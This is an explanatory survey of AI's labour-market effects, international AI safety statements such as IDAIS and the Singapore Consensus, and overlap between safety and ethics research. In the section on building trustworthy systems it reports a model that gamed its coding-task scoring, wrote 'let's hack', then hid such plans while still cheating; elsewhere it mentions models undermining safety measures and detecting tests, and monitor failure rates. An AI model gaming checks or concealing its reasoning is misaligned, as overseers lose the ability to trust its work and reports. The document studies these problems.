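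*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is more optimistic about wages but not about how much the economy will need workers. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and the arts. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, but it can grow without more supplementary work. Once computing power is abundant, AI does every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human. In both kinds of work, nobody earns more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, which extends the $3 cap to the whole economy.

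Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they fell below that level, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages. This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, because otherwise the zone would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo's starting point is also an economy with no computing power, so his result doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages, which already reflect a good deal of automation.

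Even if wages don't fall, labour's share of income approaches zero. If total wages stay at $15 trillion while output grows from $25 trillion to $1,500 trillion, workers are on average no poorer, but their share falls from 60% to 1%, and a general strike would barely affect the economy.

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects far less from AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that over ten years it would affect about 5% of tasks and cut their cost by about 14%, for a productivity gain of about 0.7%. The 5% figure is the most open to doubt, because he based it on the AI of the time and agents have improved greatly since. But even if AI affected 25% of tasks, the same savings would raise productivity by only 3.5%, far below what the AGI scenarios imply.

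### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing it. Its first premise is that economies and governments serve people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, boycotting and striking. The paper suggests it may matter even more that the institutions have never been able to function without people. The consumers who buy a company's coffee have money mainly because somebody needs their work. States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate people and extend political rights.

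The main evidence comes from rentier states, which live largely on oil or other resources. Their rulers depend less on taxpayers and can use the revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. In *The Intelligence Curse*, named after this "resource curse", Drago and Laine (2025) expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have little reason to invest in ordinary people. They focus mainly on the incentives of powerful people, while Kulveit and colleagues also think power could pass to the AI systems themselves.

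Norway is the usual counterexample. It was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast at least some of the dependence that helped create them. Slavery shows that being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to work. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people's labour but gave them no rights, because the owners could force them to work.

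The next premise is that AI will replace people in most of their roles. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cause this, because companies and armies that insist on human decisions may lose to those that don't. AI can work without rest, and employers don't owe it a minimum wage. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers turn to AI sooner.

Most of the argument that people would lose their economic leverage depends on AI progress continuing without interruption, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out they share. If progress stopped when machines could do 80% of tasks, workers would be near their highest wage in Korinek and Suh's calculation, and their strikes would be more damaging than ever.

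The remaining premises explain how the loss could spread and become permanent. AI may be more effective than people at pursuing the harmful goals that institutions already reward, such as getting people addicted to a product. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying against restrictions. Governments that automate their police have less to fear from protesters. At first people might live comfortably but have little influence. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities. This last step is the hardest to believe, since governments would have to let their citizens go hungry in an economy far richer than today's, and whether they would depends on what still constrained them.

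### Votes, ownership and law

Votes could preserve people's influence for a long time. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. They are an imperfect precedent because younger voters, who have parents and expect to retire, also have reasons to protect pensions. Elections would also protect people less if AI let a leader do without soldiers and officials, as Davidson and colleagues fear. Kulveit and colleagues add a less dramatic possibility, in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to write and explain laws, so voters choose between people who control very little.

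People who own assets would get their income from them instead of from wages. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with AGI in 20 years, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. A household whose $50,000 of shares grew at that rate would have about $260,000 after ten years, while a household with no savings and a collapsing wage would still have nothing. But early wealth may not secure lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

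Shares also have value only while courts enforce property rights. Courts might keep doing so because companies need them too, and because a government that seized its citizens' shares would frighten investors. But property law does little for people who own nothing, and a legislature can change it. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that laws drafted by AI could become too complicated for people to use without AI's help.

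All three protections depend on someone willing to enforce them, so none fully replaces the power to stop work. They are probably strongest when people establish them before their labour loses its value. That is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that disempowerment is likely.

### Losing bargaining power without losing the job

Ethics researchers have studied how workers can lose leverage without being replaced. In algorithmic management, software assigns work, monitors it, sets the pay and sometimes dismisses people. A delivery company might learn that one courier accepts a trip for £4 while another holds out for £5. If it has to pay them the same, one trip from each costs £10, but with individual offers the two trips cost £9. The first courier loses £1 a trip and may never find out. The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls setting pay individually in this way algorithmic wage discrimination.

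Data workers label images and rate chatbots' answers so that developers can train their models. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that an outsourcing company had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. OpenAI needed the work, but each worker was easy to replace and had little chance to bargain with it. Their situation was much milder than slavery, but it supports the objection from slavery because it shows that people can be essential as a group and still have very little power individually.

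The threat of being replaced by AI can also weaken workers' bargaining position. A translator who asks for a raise may drop the request if her employer mentions software that costs a tenth as much, even if the employer would never trust the software to translate a contract. In a strike, AI that can do 70% of the work badly may keep a business going long enough for the strikers to run out of money.

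### What has happened to jobs so far

Payroll records provide some of the most detailed evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP, and found no widespread job losses. Employment at these companies rose by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

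Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them, and base pay has not adjusted in the same way. The wage cap suggests the insurer would offer a new clerk less, but real employers seem more likely to keep the salary the same and leave the job unfilled. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to complement their own work.

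This pattern resembles what Luke Drago calls "pyramid replacement", in which companies replace their most junior staff first and then work upwards. He discusses the idea in Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). So far, though, there are signs of this only among the most junior staff, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP data has fallen by just 2%.

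Critics, including economists at Google, disputed the study's first version as soon as it appeared in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Higher interest rates, changes in remote work or a general slowdown in hiring could also have hurt young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
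|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

The last figure is small enough that it could be due to chance. Education is therefore the most serious alternative explanation, because graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence for the second interpretation.

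The study has other weaknesses. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The ADP sample contains too many large companies, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and Britain, but these began in 2022, which is surprisingly early if the cause was ChatGPT, released at the end of that November.

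Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim AI caused the gap. The hiring problem is real at these companies, and AI has probably contributed, but nobody knows how much. The results are also a poor test of gradual disempowerment, which concerns a time when employers no longer need experienced workers either.

### Income, influence and time

Steering technology means encouraging AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. The difference between occupations in the ADP data suggests that how people use AI matters. Governments could start with taxes, since a 10% payroll tax adds $2 to the hourly cost of the clerk and nothing to the AI's $3. But it is hard to predict which tools will replace people. The software that leaves the clerk to check claims helps her but may put nine of her colleagues out of work.

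Redistribution deals with lost income more directly. If AI makes an economy many times richer, even a modest tax could pay for a universal income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this income would make people dependent on the state when the state no longer needed them. A government that provides 90% of a family's income can punish the family for protesting by withholding the money.

Shared ownership is meant to avoid this by giving people a right to the income. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Income from a public fund therefore still depends on political decisions. Shares that people hold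 in their own names would be harder to take away.

Worker voice, which many ethics researchers favour, gives employees a say in how their employer uses AI. Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a rule that studios can't require them to use AI. An EU directive adopted in 2024 requires that a person, not software, decide whether to dismiss a platform worker. These measures would help couriers and data workers, who might wait decades for a universal income. But the writers won because the studios still needed them, so unions may have to negotiate lasting rights while they can still stop production.

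Slower deployment would give workers time to do that, and give investment time to catch up with automation. Korinek and Suh found that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, but the economy would forgo a growing share of its potential output. They also found that reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. A country that limited AI on its own might also fall behind others.

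Governments don't yet know which of these futures they face. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that policy should be adaptive because the scenarios differ so much. Adaptive policy requires early warning, and the economists and safety researchers want similar kinds of monitoring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish regular indicators of employment in exposed jobs, and Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track labour's share of income and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising until shortly before they collapse, so a government that waited for them to fall might act too late.

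## What have scientists agreed on at international gatherings since 2023?

Since 2023, scientists at international gatherings have mostly agreed on two dangers: that people will use powerful AI to cause mass harm, and that humans will lose control of it. They have also agreed on a long list of technical research topics. They have said much less jointly about concentration of power or the loss of paid work. Some of the texts are statements that every signatory endorses, while others describe the evidence and report where experts disagree.

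### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists, along with some diplomats, lawyers and policy experts. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, started the series in October 2023 with Ya-Qin Zhang of Beijing's Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell. Each of the five dialogues held so far ended with a short joint statement.

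The first International Dialogue on AI Safety took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, organized it with Russell's research centre at Berkeley (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The 19 signatories of its statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, warned that AI produces convincing misinformation, might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and could escape human control. They added that even AI that worked as its makers intended could disempower existing institutions. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

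Twenty-four people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing in March 2024. They agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". They also agreed that no system should carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or mislead its creators about whether it might cross the other red lines. The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials the next day. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement".

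Agreement was easier because the red lines leave important words such as "substantial" undefined. If a model saved a trained chemist two weeks on a poison he could have made anyway, and saved a novice two years, most people would call the second "substantial" help, but the signatories didn't say at what point between the two help becomes substantial. Somebody else has to decide that, as with the "feasible" and "reasonable" rules that Sunstein described.

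Several participants made a similar case in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a paper published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper did not come out of a gathering, and its 25 authors spoke only for themselves. They included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They named more hazards than the dialogues had, including automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance, and repeated the request for a third of research budgets.

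The Venice dialogue in September 2024 focused more on institutions. Its 31 signatories, including former Irish president Mary Robinson, wanted states to make emergency agreements about AI and developers to demonstrate to their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. The second request would reverse the usual burden of proof, under which a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous. The signatories also wanted research on ways to verify a developer's or a state's safety claims. For example, a government might want proof, without seeing the model itself, that a foreign laboratory had run a promised test.

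The Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 focused on deception. Researchers had already caught models in experiments undermining their developers' safety measures, and the 32 signatories cited several cases. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.

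The most recent dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about attacks carried out with AI. The participants drafted and signed their statement over the three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They predicted that criminals and other non-state groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), contains the most practical requests of the five. They include translating old software into programming languages that prevent common memory errors, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the data used to train open models.

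It is impressive that scientists from rival countries signed all this, particularly since some of them run laboratories or advise governments. Their agreement is evidence that concern about extreme risks crosses borders. It is weaker evidence that this concern is typical of AI researchers, because the organizers brought together people who were willing to spend several days discussing such risks. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, few AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

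### How many signatories came from outside computer science?

IDAIS lists 58 people who signed at least one of the first four statements. About 21 of them, or 36%, work mainly outside computer science, in fields such as law, diplomacy, philosophy and public policy. The estimate is based on the posts listed beside their names, or on their public careers where no post is listed, and counts executives of AI companies as computer scientists. Seven people are hard to classify, including the physicist Max Tegmark, who now does AI research, and two officials at a Chinese government technology institute. Counting all seven as working outside computer science would raise the share to 48%.

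| Dialogue | Signatories | Mainly outside computer science | Hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, 2023 | 19 | 5 | 2 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 13 | 2 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 13 | 3 |

The share of outsiders grew from about a quarter at the first two dialogues to about two-fifths at the next two. Four of the 21 outsiders worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the series, and most of the others specialize in governing AI or in international relations. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who also trained as an economist, signed all four statements. None of the signatories is known mainly for studying labour markets or auditing software for discrimination. The dialogues therefore connected safety research with diplomacy much more than with AI ethics or economics.

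### How Singapore's research agenda came about

Singapore organized a larger meeting on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It led to a research agenda by Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, wrote a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and 13 other lists of research priorities, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants then commented on the draft in several rounds, both in writing and in person.

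The contributors took part as individuals, so their employers aren't committed to anything. Tegmark and colleagues describe the result as "points of broad consensus" but don't report a vote, which means the organizers judged consensus from the comments.

They also limited the agenda to technical research and left out policy, which probably made agreement possible. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligent AI for now, while OpenAI is trying to build more powerful models, yet people from both could support better tests. This is a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement. Agreeing on what anyone should do if a model fails the tests would be much harder.

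Tegmark and colleagues also give a commercial reason for cooperation. Boeing and Airbus share safety information because a crash frightens passengers away from both companies, and AI companies have a similar interest in avoiding disasters. But some knowledge is too sensitive to share, so a company might warn its rivals that a new model could help criminals without explaining how it got the model to reveal that ability.

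### Assessing, building and controlling AI

The agenda has three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment.

Uplift studies, an example of risk assessment, measure how much AI helps people do something dangerous. Suppose 200 people without laboratory training try to plan a difficult procedure. Half can use an AI model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. If 30 people in the first group succeed and 10 in the second, the model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. The study includes the internet-only group because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little risk.

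Outsiders need access to a model to run such tests, but developers worry about theft. Tegmark and colleagues propose a double-blind arrangement in which outsiders can't see the model's inner workings and the developer can't see which tests they run, so it can't train the model to pass those particular tests.

Building a trustworthy system involves specifying what it should do, checking that this is what people want, designing it, and verifying that it behaves as specified. Specification is difficult. In one case, a model being scored on programming tasks looked for flaws in the scoring and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. When its developer trained it not to write such plans, it learned to hide them and kept cheating. Researchers therefore want to know when a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer.

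Another way to build safer systems is to deliberately leave out autonomy, generality or intelligence. Tegmark and colleagues consider AI hardest to control when it combines all three, and they suggest research on systems that lack one of them. A robotic lawnmower, for example, is autonomous but can only mow, while AlphaFold is very good at predicting the shapes of proteins but doesn't act by itself. It's unclear whether companies would sell such systems, since customers pay for agents partly because they combine all three.

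Control covers monitoring and intervention once a system is in use. For instance, if an AI agent in a hospital proposed changing a prescription, a separate model that can't act by itself would estimate the chance that the change breaks a safety rule, and block it if that chance exceeded 1%. Tegmark and colleagues want researchers to measure how often such oversight fails. If a monitor catches 95% of harmful proposals, 50 out of 1,000 get past it. A second monitor would catch most of those 50 only if it didn't share the first one's blind spots, as backups that run on the same model do.

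These categories overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons counts as design if the system is defined to include the filter, but as control if the system is defined as the language model alone.

### What changed in 2026

A second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 drew more than 100 participants from 13 countries and led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The biggest change was a fourth part on societal resilience, which the first edition had treated as a branch of control. The contributors had concluded from the growing number of incidents that preventing harm was not enough. Research on resilience includes faster repair of software flaws in critical infrastructure, shared reporting of incidents and, as in the London statement, screening DNA orders.

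The new edition also gives a more pessimistic assessment of testing. Testers may miss a model's worst behaviour, so the worst they find sets only a lower limit on how badly it can behave. Models also increasingly detect that they are being tested. Casper and Mindermann cite an evaluation in which Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found that a Claude model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment.

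The 2026 edition addresses some concerns of ethics researchers more closely. It has sections for policymakers on child safety, sexual deepfakes and mental health, and it recommends introducing chatbots gradually while measuring their effects on users, as in a clinical trial. Its contributors include Rumman Chowdhury, a prominent AI ethics researcher who also contributed in 2025. But none of its seven policy areas is about discrimination or employment, and the one called "AI agents in the economy" is about making agents reliable enough for businesses to adopt.

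A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The contributors consider some principles much better established than others, and they say research on how groups of agents behave is still at an early stage.

### Texts that record disagreement

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to summarize the evidence. According to the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. A country that supports the Safety Report has therefore not necessarily accepted its findings, and the writers don't have to remove a sentence because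 one government dislikes it.

The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are also more varied than IDAIS's signatories. Its author list includes the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the political scientist Helen Margetts, and Acemoglu, the economist who expects modest productivity gains from AI. It also includes Arvind Narayanan, who often criticizes exaggerated claims about AI, and Davidson and Hadshar, who warned of AI-enabled coups. The outside reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which both work on AI's effects on society.

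People with such different views could agree on a text because it describes their disagreements. According to the first edition, published in January 2025 and quoted by Tegmark and colleagues, experts broadly agreed that AI at the time could not cause a loss of human control. Some thought such a loss was implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The Ditchley signatories had called the same danger a serious risk, so someone who read only their statement could easily overestimate how much experts agree.

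The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a 2025 meeting in Athens that discussed red lines. It lists ideas that "gathered notable support" but that not all participants agreed on. This shows less agreement than a signed declaration would, but not requiring unanimity may have let the organizers include subjects, such as autonomous weapons, that would otherwise have been left out.

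In August 2025, the UN General Assembly also created a 40-member scientific panel to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year. The panel's summaries must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, so its role is closer to the Safety Report's than to the dialogues'.

### Which of the five hazards do the texts name?

In this table, "yes" means a text names the hazard itself, and "partly" means it names a related danger. The answers for the long Safety Reports reflect only the main risk categories.

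| Text | Concentration of power | Unreliable AI in critical systems | Manipulation | Autonomous weapons | Loss of paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley statement, 2023 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Venice statement, 2024 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| London statement, 2026 | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
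| First Safety Report, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Tegmark and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Casper and Mindermann, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| The Future Society, on Athens 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No text names all five hazards, and none of the five signed statements fully names even one. The Venice signatories named only the general risks of malicious use and loss of control, and otherwise relied on the Beijing statement's red lines. The Beijing signatories were worried about AI gaining power for itself, whereas Davidson and colleagues fear that people will use AI to seize power. Similarly, the London signatories wanted to protect hospitals and power grids from attackers, but a hospital's own AI can also fail without an attack.

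Autonomous weapons are the most surprising omission, given how many AI researchers signed the 2015 letter against them. When the texts mention weapons, these are nearly always biological, chemical or nuclear ones that AI might help somebody make. Casper and Mindermann come slightly closer by suggesting tests of whether general-purpose vision models would help people misuse autonomous drones. Scientists may have left the subject to the treaty talks in Geneva. The subject would also be awkward to raise at a meeting of Chinese and American experts, some of whom advise governments that are developing such weapons.

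Only the longer documents mention jobs, and a mention doesn't mean that jobs are a priority. Tegmark and colleagues list labour and market concentration among the effects that field studies should measure, but give neither its own section. The Safety Report gives jobs more weight. According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, the report's systemic risks include effects on the labour market and threats to human autonomy. Market concentration was a separate category in the report's first edition but not in the second.

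Gatherings with other kinds of participants covered other subjects. After the Bletchley summit, four British academies, covering the humanities, social sciences, science, medicine and engineering, called for action on both AI's immediate effects on people's "lives and livelihoods" and longer-term concerns about existential risk, in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. In July 2026, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and religious leaders, met in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war, according to European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*. The hazards scientists agree on therefore depend a good deal on who attends and what the organizers ask them to discuss.

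### What governments and companies did next

It is hard to trace any particular programme to these texts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's digital technology agency, ITU, says that informal dialogues such as those at Ditchley and in Beijing informed later official negotiations. This is plausible because the scientists met officials in Beijing and Shanghai and policymakers in Venice, but governments were already planning summits and safety institutes when the series began.

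Some of the research has received funding. Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. A month earlier, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million, to build a "Scientist AI" that could serve as the kind of monitor described in the hospital example. The Singapore agenda includes this idea, but Bengio had published it first, so its inclusion is more a reflection of his project than the reason for it.

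The request for a third of research budgets seems to have had little effect. Casper and Mindermann wrote in July 2026 that investment in AI capabilities was still outpacing work on safety. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For child sexual abuse material, for example, they consider the science fairly mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. More research would not solve that problem. Laws and incentives might, but the Singapore agenda leaves them out.

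## How far does research already overlap, and what joint research has been proposed?

Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with people from their own field, but both fields now work on some of the same technical questions, such as how to explain a model's decisions. Most of the evidence comes from Roytburg and Miller, who measured collaboration between researchers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who compared what the two fields write about. Neither study treats security or economics as a separate field.

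### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They searched these for 216 keywords and had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers, whose authors they labelled by keyword as safety, ethics or mixed. They then drew a network of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, connecting any two who had co-written a paper.

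The study's main measure is homophily, the share of co-author connections that join people with the same label. It was 83.1%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two groups were the same size and people chose co-authors at random. Among connections involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Both are lower than the overall figure because a connection between the two fields counts in each field's percentage but only once in the total.

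The labels create some of this separation. A researcher counts as purely safety only if all her papers have safety keywords and no ethics keywords. She can't have written a paper with a purely ethics researcher, because that paper would have changed at least one of their labels. Any joint paper counts toward each author's label, which makes the authors look more alike. The researchers checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't correct the problem, because shuffling breaks the link between labels and papers. The divide is probably real but smaller than 83.1% suggests.

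They also studied the people who link the two fields. If Ana and Chloe have never written a paper together, but each has written one with Ben, the shortest path between them goes through Ben. The best-connected 5% of researchers were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. (The paper's abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.) However, the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with safety or ethics. In any such network, a few people have a great many co-authors, and most paths go through them.

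To see how much depends on these people, Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected researchers from the network and measured it again.

| Researchers removed | Connections within one field | Cross-field paths through the top 5% | The same paths with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

With 400 researchers removed, or about 9% of the network, homophily reached 90.7%. The best-connected researchers account for more than their share of work across the fields, and that work would suffer if they retired or lost interest. But the table doesn't support the paper's claim that links between the fields collapse much faster than in the comparison networks. The share of paths through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network and by 39 in the comparison network with shuffled labels.

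The distance between the fields is also modest. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of another random ethics researcher.

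Co-authorship also misses much of the contact between researchers, who can read, cite and argue with each other for years without writing anything together. The study leaves out journals and preprints as well.

### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences with 1,780 safety papers, mostly from 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers. They first measured how similar the texts were, using a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

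The average similarity between the fields has risen, mainly because safety papers have become more like the typical ethics paper. This may reflect shared interests, but the researchers warn that AI writing tools may also be making scientific prose more uniform. Another possible reason is that both fields now write about chatbots. A paper on whether a chatbot insults women would use many of the same words as one on whether it deceives its testers, even though their questions are mostly different.

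The researchers did the more informative part of the study by hand. They listed 60 risks that ethics papers discuss and 56 that safety papers discuss, and one of them assigned each paper up to three risks after reading its title and abstract. The fields overlapped where ethics papers fitted risks on the safety list or safety papers fitted risks on the ethics list. The researchers highlight seven shared categories, though a second reader might have drawn the boundaries differently.

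| Shared category | What ethics researchers mostly ask | What safety researchers mostly ask |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of explanation | Can people understand a decision and act on the explanation? | What is happening inside the model, and can anyone control it? |
| Badly specified requirements | Where do people and AI misunderstand each other, and what biases emerge in use? | Does the design reflect what the system should do and can do? |
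| Poor benchmarks and reproducibility | Do tests measure fair outcomes? | Do tests reveal weak performance, misuse and dangerous abilities? |
| Inadequate governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong? | Does the system stay reliable throughout its life? |
| Lack of data transparency | Where did the data come from, and is any of it abusive or protected by copyright? | What has the model memorized, and how well does it generalize? |
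| Changing data | Does a fair system stay fair? | Does an accurate system stay accurate? |
| Malicious use | Could someone use the system to impersonate or abuse people? | Could someone get past its safeguards or corrupt its training? |

Most of these are problems with how people build, test and govern AI, whereas the surveys mainly ranked harms. Malicious use is the closest match to a risk ranked near the top of the surveys. Changing data and badly specified requirements are among the causes of unreliable AI in critical systems. The other four hazards that recur across the fields are missing, although papers in one field or the other discuss some of them. For example, AI-assisted coups are on the safety list, and algorithmic management at work is almost entirely an ethics topic.

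The selection of papers probably explains part of this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded safety papers about a single application, such as AI for electrical grids, so they left out much of the work on critical systems. The shared problems are still worth studying, because work on several hazards depends on solving them. Without a good benchmark, nobody can tell whether a chatbot manipulates its users or whether a diagnostic tool will work at another hospital. Researchers can build better tests together even if they disagree about which hazard is worst.

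Ethics and safety research also share methods. Both try to learn people's values and preferences, protect systems against attack, improve how people and AI work together, explain what models do, and develop the underlying mathematics. They often use the same tool for different purposes. For example, both use autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to turn data into a new representation and then reconstruct the data from it. Ethics researchers use them to study bias in what models learn, and safety researchers use them to find concepts that people can understand.

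Work on human values shows why a shared method may not be enough. Suppose 60% of the people rating a chatbot's answers prefer blunt advice and 40% prefer gentle advice. A system trained to please the majority could be blunt every time. An engineer might consider the preference learned, whereas an ethics researcher would ask what happened to the other 40% and who chose the raters. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in designing it, but the study found almost no safety research that did this. It also found no ethics research on monitoring a model's written reasoning.

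### Four ways of handling the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the fields deal with their differences. Suppose a university invites researchers from both fields to discuss a chatbot that screens job applicants.

- **Radical confrontation:** They try to discredit each other. A safety researcher calls bias a trivial problem, and an ethics researcher accuses him of promoting science fiction on behalf of technology companies.
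- **Disengagement:** They avoid the subject, perhaps by saying that everyone should get on with the technical work.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence:** The university puts fairness on the morning panel and alignment on the afternoon one. Everybody is polite, and nobody asks whether making the chatbot harder to trick would also make it reject more good applicants.
- **Critical bridging:** They test the chatbot together, look for problems they share and write down what they still disagree about.

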